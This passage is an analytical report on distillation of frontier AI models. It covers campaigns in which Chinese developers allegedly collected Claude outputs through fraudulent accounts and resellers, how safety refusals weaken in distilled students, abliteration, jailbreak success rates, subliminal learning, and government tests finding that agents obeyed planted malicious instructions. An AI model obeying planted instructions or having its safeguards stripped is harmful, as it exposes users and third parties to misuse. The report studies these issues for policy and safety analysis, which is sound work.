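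The second limit is what the data cover. The broad conversations of 2023 contained few questions like those in the factual test, and the student got worse at that test. But leaving a subject out of the data does not always prevent the student from learning it. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits they used for distillation. The student at first missed many of the 3s in the test, mainly because it had learned that 3 was a very unlikely answer. After they corrected the one setting that caused this, it recognised 98.6% of them, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits had contained enough information about what a 3 looks like.

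An API customer doesn't get those probabilities, but reasoning may spread in a comparable way. A habit of checking each step helps in any subject where the base model knows the facts. Anthropic argues that a distiller who captures a model's general reasoning can gain in domains they never asked about. The s1 experiment modestly supports this. Most of its questions were mathematical, but the score on graduate-level science rose from 49.0 to 56.6. It wasn't a clean test, because some of the 1,000 examples came from other sciences.

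The third limit is how much the developer trains the student after distillation. A student that only imitates will usually perform worse than its teacher. DeepSeek stopped after fine-tuning because it wanted to demonstrate distillation alone, and it expected that reinforcement learning would raise its students' scores substantially. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and DeepSeek's early attempts with small models failed because they didn't start with one. A 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model became repetitive as their answers grew longer, and made no real progress on AIME. A few thousand good traces can bring a model to the point where reinforcement learning starts to work, and the model can then improve on tasks with checkable answers without further queries to the teacher.

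Combining distillation with reinforcement learning also makes it harder to tell how much the teacher contributed, because the finished model's score depends on the base model, the teacher's outputs and the developer's own training. To measure the teacher's contribution, someone would have to repeat the same reinforcement learning from the same base model without the teacher's data. A company that secretly distilled a competitor's model has little reason to run that experiment or publish the results.

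## Dangerous capabilities and lost safeguards in the student model

Filtering may not keep dangerous skills out of student models, even if a developer's classifiers block every answer about pathogens or computer attacks and so prevent distillers from training on them. Anthropic says in its September report that, in its own research, a model distilled from a leading one "can help achieve dangerous capabilities", including biological and cyber ones, even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects.

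Anthropic disclosed this result in a single sentence, without naming the teacher or the student or giving test scores or the number of exchanges. "Little" is vague, since even 1% of a campaign of 400,000 exchanges would be 4,000 examples. "Help achieve" could mean a few more points on a quiz or practical assistance with a weapon. Anthropic also reported no comparison with the same base model trained on text from another source. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) does provide public evidence of a similar effect. It found that training on harmless-looking outputs of a safeguarded model recovered about 40% of the capability gap in a hazardous domain, and more with stronger teachers.

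A student model can gain dangerous capabilities because dangerous tasks consist largely of ordinary skills. An agent that attacks a program has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it might fail, test the guess and work out what went wrong. A programmer who repairs the same flaw does nearly all of this too, so a classifier that blocked these steps would also block much of the debugging that customers pay for. The student can learn these skills from legitimate exchanges, and its base model may already have learned the specialist facts from papers and manuals.

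Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful project has nine ordinary steps and one specialist step, and fails if any step fails. Before distillation, the student succeeds at each ordinary step 80% of the time and at the specialist step 50% of the time. Distillation raises the first figure to 95% and leaves the second unchanged:

$$0.80^9\times0.5\approx0.07,\qquad 0.95^9\times0.5\approx0.32.$$

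The student's chance of completing the project more than quadruples, even though it learned nothing about the dangerous step. But if it could do that step only 1% of the time, its overall chance would stay below 1% no matter how good it became at the other steps. Filtering therefore protects best when the specialist knowledge is rare and the student cannot get it elsewhere.

### Why safeguards stay behind

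Anthropic also says in the report that its safeguards do not transfer when another company distills its models. Most of them could not transfer, because they are outside the model. The distiller receives only the answers that got past the classifiers and account checks, and a student model cannot learn to reproduce these controls from those answers. If the student's developer adds its own classifiers and then publishes the weights, the weights will not include those classifiers either.

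Refusals are text, so a student trained on harmful requests paired with the teacher's refusals will learn to refuse similar requests. But a distiller who wants a model that is better at programming has no need to send harmful requests, and one who keeps only successful answers will discard refusals. Any refusals by the finished student will then come mostly from its own developer's safety training, which later training can weaken.

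Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues measured this weakening in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026). They took three small models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled larger models from the same families into them, using a standard set of harmless instructions. One version of the training used the usual chat format, with special markers showing who was speaking, and another used plain text. For comparison, they fine-tuned the small models on the same data without a teacher. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled on the test where distillation in chat format did the most damage.

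| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Other tests showed less damage. On AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, every distilled student still fulfilled fewer than 6% of requests. For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher did about as much damage as distillation, which suggests that further training itself was the main cause. A developer could therefore weaken a student's refusals by accident, even without harmful data.

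Budathoki and colleagues found the largest safety losses when both teacher and student used the chat format, which is also the natural choice for someone building a chatbot. When one model used the chat format and the other used plain text, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose by less than 2.5 points on both tests and in both model families they checked. These figures suggest that large losses depend on both formats, although the paper concludes that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. The students had only 2 to 3 billion parameters and learned partly from the teacher's probabilities, which an API customer rarely sees, so the size of the effect may differ in a commercial campaign.

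Deliberately distilling refusals does not reliably solve the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models resist jailbreaks by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against the teacher only 3.1% of the time, but the students became less safe than before. The proposed explanation is that distillation magnified the teacher's small weaknesses and erased some of the students' earlier safety training. The students were also trained on the teacher's refusals without the reasoning that produced them.

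*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that students trained on a teacher's reasoning about safety still differ from their teachers in how safe they are, and that a more capable teacher did not always produce a safer student. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests one reason. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the decision to refuse depended heavily on the first sentence of the reasoning trace, whereas in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B it developed more gradually. The distilled model may have learned to imitate careful deliberation without fully using it to decide, although the two models also differ in other ways.

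Some good behavior survives distillation, and a test of one kind of safety is weak evidence about another. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models leaked private information in 49.7% of cases under one kind of attack, compared with 96.5% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. But they gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%).

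### Government tests of suspected students

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has tested models from several companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, including DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

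Results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026, were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a stated malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

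In July, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had recently accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

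These tests don't show that distillation caused the weak safeguards. The agencies do not mention distillation in their accounts of DeepSeek and Kimi K3, and a company could get the same results without a teacher model by neglecting safety training. GLM-5.2's better results on refusals suggest that the student's developer has considerable influence over its safeguards. Testing the same base model before and after distillation would separate the two causes, but outsiders do not have the intermediate versions.

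CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, while the American models had the classifiers and other controls that ordinary customers face. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse, but a good measure of what an attacker would encounter, because GLM-5.2's downloaded weights come with no external safeguards.

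CAISI tried to get past refusals only by changing the prompt, and it notes that people who have the open weights can remove refusals altogether. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### What a student's developer can add or remove

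Kimi K3's capabilities give some support to filtering. The two institutes used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. According to The Decoder, K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, whereas the American models reached it on about 20 flaws.

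In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it had some dangerous skill, but UK AISI and CAISI warn that the simulated network had no active defenders.

K3 did much better on general tests than on cyber tests, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for attacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would teach programming well but exploit development badly. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills after safeguards degraded its results, and turned to less protected models. This also suggests that blocking answers hinders distillation. But Moonshot may simply have done less cyber training of its own, and K3's overall cyber rating is based on one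 benchmark.

Whatever the cause, the weakness did not last. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on general text. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro trained without any precautions solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

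*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot did not set out to train a model to hack. The company found that hacking ability rose steadily with the amount of post-training, and traced it to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. If that explanation is right, a student model can acquire, through its own developer's training, capabilities that the teacher's classifiers blocked. Moonshot did not publish the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether answers from other companies' models also contributed.

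Moonshot removed the security material from both stages before releasing the weights, but kept the general programming tasks. The released model solved 81.0% of the test. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot removed the material voluntarily, and a teacher model's developer cannot make a distiller do the same.

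The filtering had a modest effect, removing 9.5 of the 57.2 points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth. The result looks somewhat better from a defender's point of view, since the share of flaws the model failed to exploit doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. The test gave the model the source code, a short hint and three attempts, so a real attacker might find the work harder. However, an attacker could instead use DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

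Moonshot could remove security material from its own training data and tasks, and the released model still solved 81.0% of the test. A teacher company that only filters the answers it sells has much less control over what a student model learns, because it cannot remove security material from the student's other data or choose the tasks on which the student is later trained.

### Skills that a teacher has but withholds

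A filter looks for dangerous content that a person or a classifier could recognise. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) tested whether outputs can carry something that no reader would find in them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on the numbers sometimes acquires the obsession and, when asked for its favourite animal, answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

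The effect depends on the teacher and the student sharing a base model. Suppose that both start from the same weights and that further training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For some input, let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs change when the weights change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this movement agrees with the teacher's, take the product of the two:

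$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge0.$$

The result is never negative, so copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, either moves the student partly in the direction the teacher moved or has no effect along that direction. If the models have different base weights, each has its own matrix and the product can have either sign. This matches Cloud and colleagues' finding that traits generally did not pass between models with different base weights.

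The formula gives the direction of the change but not its size. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, a student may inherit little or nothing in this way when its developer trains all of its weights.

If a teacher model withholds a dangerous skill, the risk of passing it on through subliminal learning is greatest when a developer distills its own models or an outsider has the same base model as the teacher. In those cases, removing every dangerous passage from the teacher's outputs might still let something related to the skill through. A rival with a different base model would have to learn the skill from the content of the answers. The experiments that passed on a fondness for cats through numbers are weak evidence that complex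 skills can spread this way, because such a preference is a much simpler change than the ability to develop exploits.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove an ability from a model, but it often only hides the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) trained students from random weights on the outputs of teachers that had gone through unlearning. The students copied the teachers' behavior but did not acquire the hidden ability, and training the ability into them was much harder than restoring it in the teachers.

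An ability that stays in the teacher's weights and never affects its outputs does not pass to a new student, which helps a developer that wants to withhold a skill. A classifier blocks answers on forbidden subjects, but the model behind it still uses many of the same skills in its permitted answers, so a student may learn them there. Unlearning, which suppresses the skill in the model itself, would protect better against distillation, but could also make the model worse at legitimate work such as finding and repairing security flaws.

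A rival also rarely starts from random weights. Lee and colleagues trained a model that already had an unwanted skill to imitate one that had never learned it. The model's behavior changed, but the skill could still be recovered. A rival's base model may have learned a good deal about biology and computer security from public text. Training it on answers that avoid those subjects would not erase that knowledge, and could make the model better at using it.

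## How rivals collect outputs at scale

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In its September report, Anthropic attributes the distillation campaigns it has disrupted since February 2026 to seven Chinese developers. Because these developers could not sign up as customers, they found other ways to obtain Claude's answers.

### Ways to get the answers

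A distiller can open accounts under false identities and pay with stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. In February, Anthropic reported that fraudsters most often got in through its accounts for education, security research and startups. A company can also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among its developers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described this method in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns.

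More often, distillers go through resellers known as transfer stations. A transfer station keeps a large stock of accounts, sends each customer's request through one of them and passes back the answer. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. If Anthropic bans an account, the reseller opens another. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

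Many of a reseller's customers may only want to use Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the American think tank SCSP, warns that a relay does not by itself prove that every customer is distilling.

Cloud companies also sell access to leading models, and so do model routers, which offer many developers' models through one API. According to the three agencies, some of these intermediaries automatically obscure who sent a request. Distillers spread their traffic over several routes, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. When a provider blocks one route, the distillers' software switches to another.

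A developer can also obtain a model's answers without sending it any requests. Some resellers and routing services save their users' exchanges, usually without telling them, and sell the transcripts. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts it had bought this way. It also reports that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect users' exchanges.

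These transcripts have an advantage over anything a distiller could write, because they contain realistic requests from paying customers about problems they actually have. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that getting good requests is now often the hardest part of building a dataset for fine-tuning. The traffic also looks like ordinary use, because the customers are using the model for their own purposes and the distillation happens only when someone later trains on the transcripts.

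According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also used their own customers' requests to collect Claude's outputs. Moonshot forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected customers who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi answered customers with its own MiMo models and replayed the sessions through Claude afterwards.

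The forwarding also exposed those customers' data to an American company. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to what looked like Kimi and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded live credentials for a Russian government database.

Anthropic reports that in some of these campaigns, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu extracted reasoning traces that Anthropic doesn't normally show to customers. Student models gain much more from traces than from answers alone, so the same number of exchanges is more useful when it includes them.

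### The disclosed campaigns

Almost all the public counts come from Anthropic. Besides its February and September publications, it sent a letter about Alibaba to two US senators in June, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Google's count appears in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

| Disclosure | Company accused | Period counted | Accounts | Exchanges |
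|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | – | about 24,000 for all three companies | over 13 million |
| | Moonshot | – | | over 3.4 million |
| | DeepSeek | – | | over 150,000 |
| Google, February 2026 | – | – | – | 100,000 |
| Anthropic's letter, June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | about 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 3,500 at the peak | over 151 million |
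| | Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | over 23 million |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | – | over 12.1 million |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation | over 3.4 million |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. This total excludes the June figure because its period overlaps with the later count for Alibaba. The June letter implies about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the September report about 1.6 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million. Either Alibaba sharply increased its collection after the letter or Anthropic had at first missed much of it.

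The companies are also hard to rank because Anthropic counted their requests over different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers two weeks, while Moonshot's covers three months. Per day, DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests as Moonshot. DeepSeek's total for those two weeks in July was also about 80 times the number of exchanges Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

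OpenAI complained before Anthropic did, accusing DeepSeek of extracting reasoning traces through its API when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Interconnects. OpenAI reported distillation attacks again in February 2026, as did Google and Anthropic, and described a coordinated campaign that September. The US government took up the complaint in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports on a memo in which the science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models.

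### What a campaign costs

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their cost, so any estimate of it depends on assumptions. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 model and writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggested in February that an exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. On that assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

Anthropic's list price for recent Opus models has been about $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. Coding agents resend much of the session's history at every step, so most of the tokens in such traffic are input. If the input share is 80%, the average price is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 dollars per million tokens. The low estimate of the campaign's price, in dollars, is then

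$$151\times10^{6}\times\frac{10{,}000}{10^{6}}\times 9\approx 13.6\times10^{6},$$

and the high estimate, with 25,000 tokens per exchange, is about $34 million. If every token had been output, the range would be $38 million to $94 million. Alibaba probably paid less than list price, because resellers can use shared subscriptions, stolen cards and other people's API keys, and developers charge less for input they have recently processed.

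DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is lower than all of these estimates, but it covers only the computing for the official training run, not earlier research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. So even the largest known campaign probably cost a fraction of what a leading developer spends, though far more than the word "copying" suggests. The distiller still has to filter the answers and train the student model.

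The three agencies call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of data from distillation. According to their advisory, six companies together obtained "billions of tokens" since late 2024. At $9 per million tokens, even 100 billion would have cost only $0.9 million. Including these purchases would therefore change the figure little, unless DeepSeek bought far more than the agencies' wording implies. Their objection makes more sense if they mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equivalent data itself.

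A company that can't buy enough chips may value an API more for its hardware than for its price, since the teacher model runs on the provider's chips. Interconnects argues that reaching a banned API is much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors.

### Testing the agencies' advisory

In their September 8, 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu), and call distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development. They add that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this wording is cautious, since the government could have known about the distillation without directing it.

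The agencies base the word "core" on the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication. Scale is weak evidence, because a company can collect a lot of data and find most of it useless. Evidence linking particular teacher models to particular student models would be stronger, and the advisory tries to provide it by listing the teacher models each company used. Readers can check those lists against release dates.

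The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled its teacher models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Teacher on DeepSeek's list | Release | Before R1? | By mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | no | yes |
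| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no | yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | barely |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no | no |

Of the teachers in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o existed when DeepSeek trained the original R1. The table also lists "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't exactly match any OpenAI model's name.

The agencies may have meant whole model families. DeepSeek released a new R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 in March, August and later that year, and these could have been trained on outputs from some of the newer teachers. But the advisory dates R1 to early 2025, and its end date of mid-2025 would be wrong on this reading, because three of the teachers came out after that. The newer teachers also can't have contributed to the results that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

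MiniMax's list has a similar but smaller problem. It includes Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, about three weeks after MiniMax released the student model, M2. A later version of M2 could have used Gemini 3 Pro. StepFun's list fits the period the agencies give.

The most important claim for current models is that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had made the same accusation on July 22: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Fable 5 went on sale on June 9 (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic suspended access for everyone because of a US export order, and it restored access on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Moonshot released K3 on July 16,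 so it had about 18 days, in two separate periods, to collect Fable's answers and train on them.

That is far too short to influence K3's pretraining but long enough for some late fine-tuning, which can take hours once the data are ready. A prepared company can also collect data quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Lambert nevertheless thinks that Fable probably had no effect on K3, given the dates. Anthropic's September report does not support the accusation either. Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the attempt on Fable described in the report was Zhipu's. The government may know something that Anthropic did not publish, but on the public evidence K3 is much more likely to have been trained on outputs from Opus than from Fable.

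Z.ai's GLM-5.2 raises similar doubts. The agencies write that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and Anthropic's count of Zhipu's traffic runs into July, so at least part of that traffic came too late to train the model. CAISI (2026) put the model's overall capabilities at about the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before. This result doesn't rule out distillation, since a student model can fall that far short of its teachers, but reaching that level doesn't require teachers as recent as the ones Graphistry named.

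These errors do not rule out that the companies distilled American models, but they do show that the agencies were careless in matching teacher models to student models. The advisory therefore deserves less weight on what each student model learned than on how the companies obtained access.

### From traffic to training

Anthropic has better evidence for its claims about the number of exchanges and which accounts acted together than for some of its other claims, because it holds the requests, their timing, the payment details and the network addresses. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns.

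Identifying the company behind the accounts requires inference, though the evidence is often fairly direct. In February, Anthropic used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product plans. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated some of Anthropic's attributions.

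The content of a request can reveal its purpose too. Zhipu sent captured reasoning traces back to Claude to be cleaned for training. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor the training runs. Such requests are more direct evidence than volume because the distillers told Claude what the work was for.

Anthropic can't observe the training itself, except where a distiller runs it through Claude. A developer may discard most of what it collects. Anthropic reports that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it forwarded, but doesn't say how many Moonshot used for training. Zhipu used most of the three million exchanges it sent in ten days to clean data. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant, to build infrastructure and training environments. Such exchanges help a rival but aren't examples for a student model to imitate. The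 published counts therefore don't measure how much training data each company gained. They also omit whatever Anthropic failed to detect, and transcripts that its rivals bought from others.

Claims about finished models need even more inference. Anthropic writes that Alibaba used reasoning traces from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to distill Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But the traffic Anthropic counted ran from May to July 2026, after Alibaba had released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February. If Claude's outputs were used to train those first models, they came from earlier exchanges that Anthropic has not counted publicly.

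All the companies that supplied these figures compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also has a policy interest. It supports American export controls on chips, and argued in February that distillation makes the controls look ineffective because observers mistake capabilities taken from American models for Chinese innovation. In its June letter, which reached the senators shortly before a hearing on AI, Anthropic called the attacks "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors", according to Lawfare.

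Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it downloaded their books from pirate libraries. This history is relevant to how much sympathy the company deserves, but not to whether its counts are right. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason for caution, particularly about claims that outsiders cannot check, such as those about how much a student model gained.

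### China's replies

None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reported. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to the Associated Press (2026).

The commerce ministry gave more of an argument. In its first reply, on July 27, about the Kimi K3 accusation, it pointed to the "extremely short interval" between the release of American models and Chinese ones, and to Chinese models that it said already lead the world in some respects (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The interval is a fair objection to the claim about Fable. It is a much weaker objection to claims of distillation in general,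 because a student model can learn from last year's teacher models, and a company that copies quickly will also release its models soon after its rivals do.

In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce states that the advisory's allegations have no basis in fact or law. It defends distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and argues that American companies' technical reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also calls geographic restrictions in user agreements an abuse of market power.

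American companies do distill other developers' models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 essay by a researcher at the American company Zyphra, describes doing so. But distilling an open-weight model whose license permits it is different from collecting answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and the ministry's reply does not address the accounts.

### How much distillation explains

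Several researchers who build models accept that the campaigns took place but doubt that they explain much of China's progress. In February, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the exchanges collected by MiniMax and Moonshot could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that he would not call distillation a crucial factor. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. Distilling well also takes research, because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse.

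Lambert mainly argues that in reinforcement learning, a student model has to generate its own attempts, which account for most of the computing and which another company's model cannot supply. In his later analysis, he describes distillation as a way to start the process. A developer collects perhaps a million requests with good answers, fine-tunes on them to give the model a basic habit of reasoning, and then runs a long series of further training steps. As reinforcement learning contributes more to the final result, the first step contributes less. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distilled data mostly provide a "cold start" and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

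A cold start can still be essential even if it accounts for a small share of the final score, because the other gains may depend on it. Without one, DeepSeek's early small models became repetitive during reinforcement learning and made no real progress. Lambert himself thinks distillation is very useful when a developer enters a new field, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

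Lambert's February estimate is also out of date. It was based on 16 million exchanges, and seven months later Anthropic disclosed more than nine times as many for Alibaba alone. By his figures for tokens per exchange, Alibaba's traffic was 75 to 190 times the size of the 20-billion-token fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, which is more than a cold start needs. Alibaba may have discarded most of it, used it in an earlier stage of training, or used Claude for a lot of work besides distillation.

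Alibaba's campaign also weakens the argument in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. The essay argued that independent Chinese labs distill because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies need distillation much less because they can use data from the rest of the business. When it appeared, Anthropic had accused only independent labs. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi, and Alibaba's campaign is the largest it has measured.

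Benchmark scores don't settle the dispute because, as SCSP acknowledges, they cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering. By SCSP's approximate reading of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 tests, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then widened to 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore came before any period for which Anthropic has published dated counts, though it could still have depended on earlier, unrecorded distillation.

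*On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* takes a middle position, calling the model "somewhat distilled". It places Kimi K3 about six months behind the leading closed models, with a smaller gap in post-training than in pretraining. Distillation by fine-tuning would produce that pattern, but so would a good post-training team with too few chips for pretraining.

The companies' own behavior suggests that they think the answers are valuable. Alibaba kept collecting through repeated bans, and Moonshot and DeepSeek took the risk of sending their customers' secrets to an American competitor. By contrast, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But if a campaign costs tens of millions of dollars at most, a large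 company would find it worthwhile even for a modest improvement, so this evidence doesn't show that distillation is the "core" of anyone's development.

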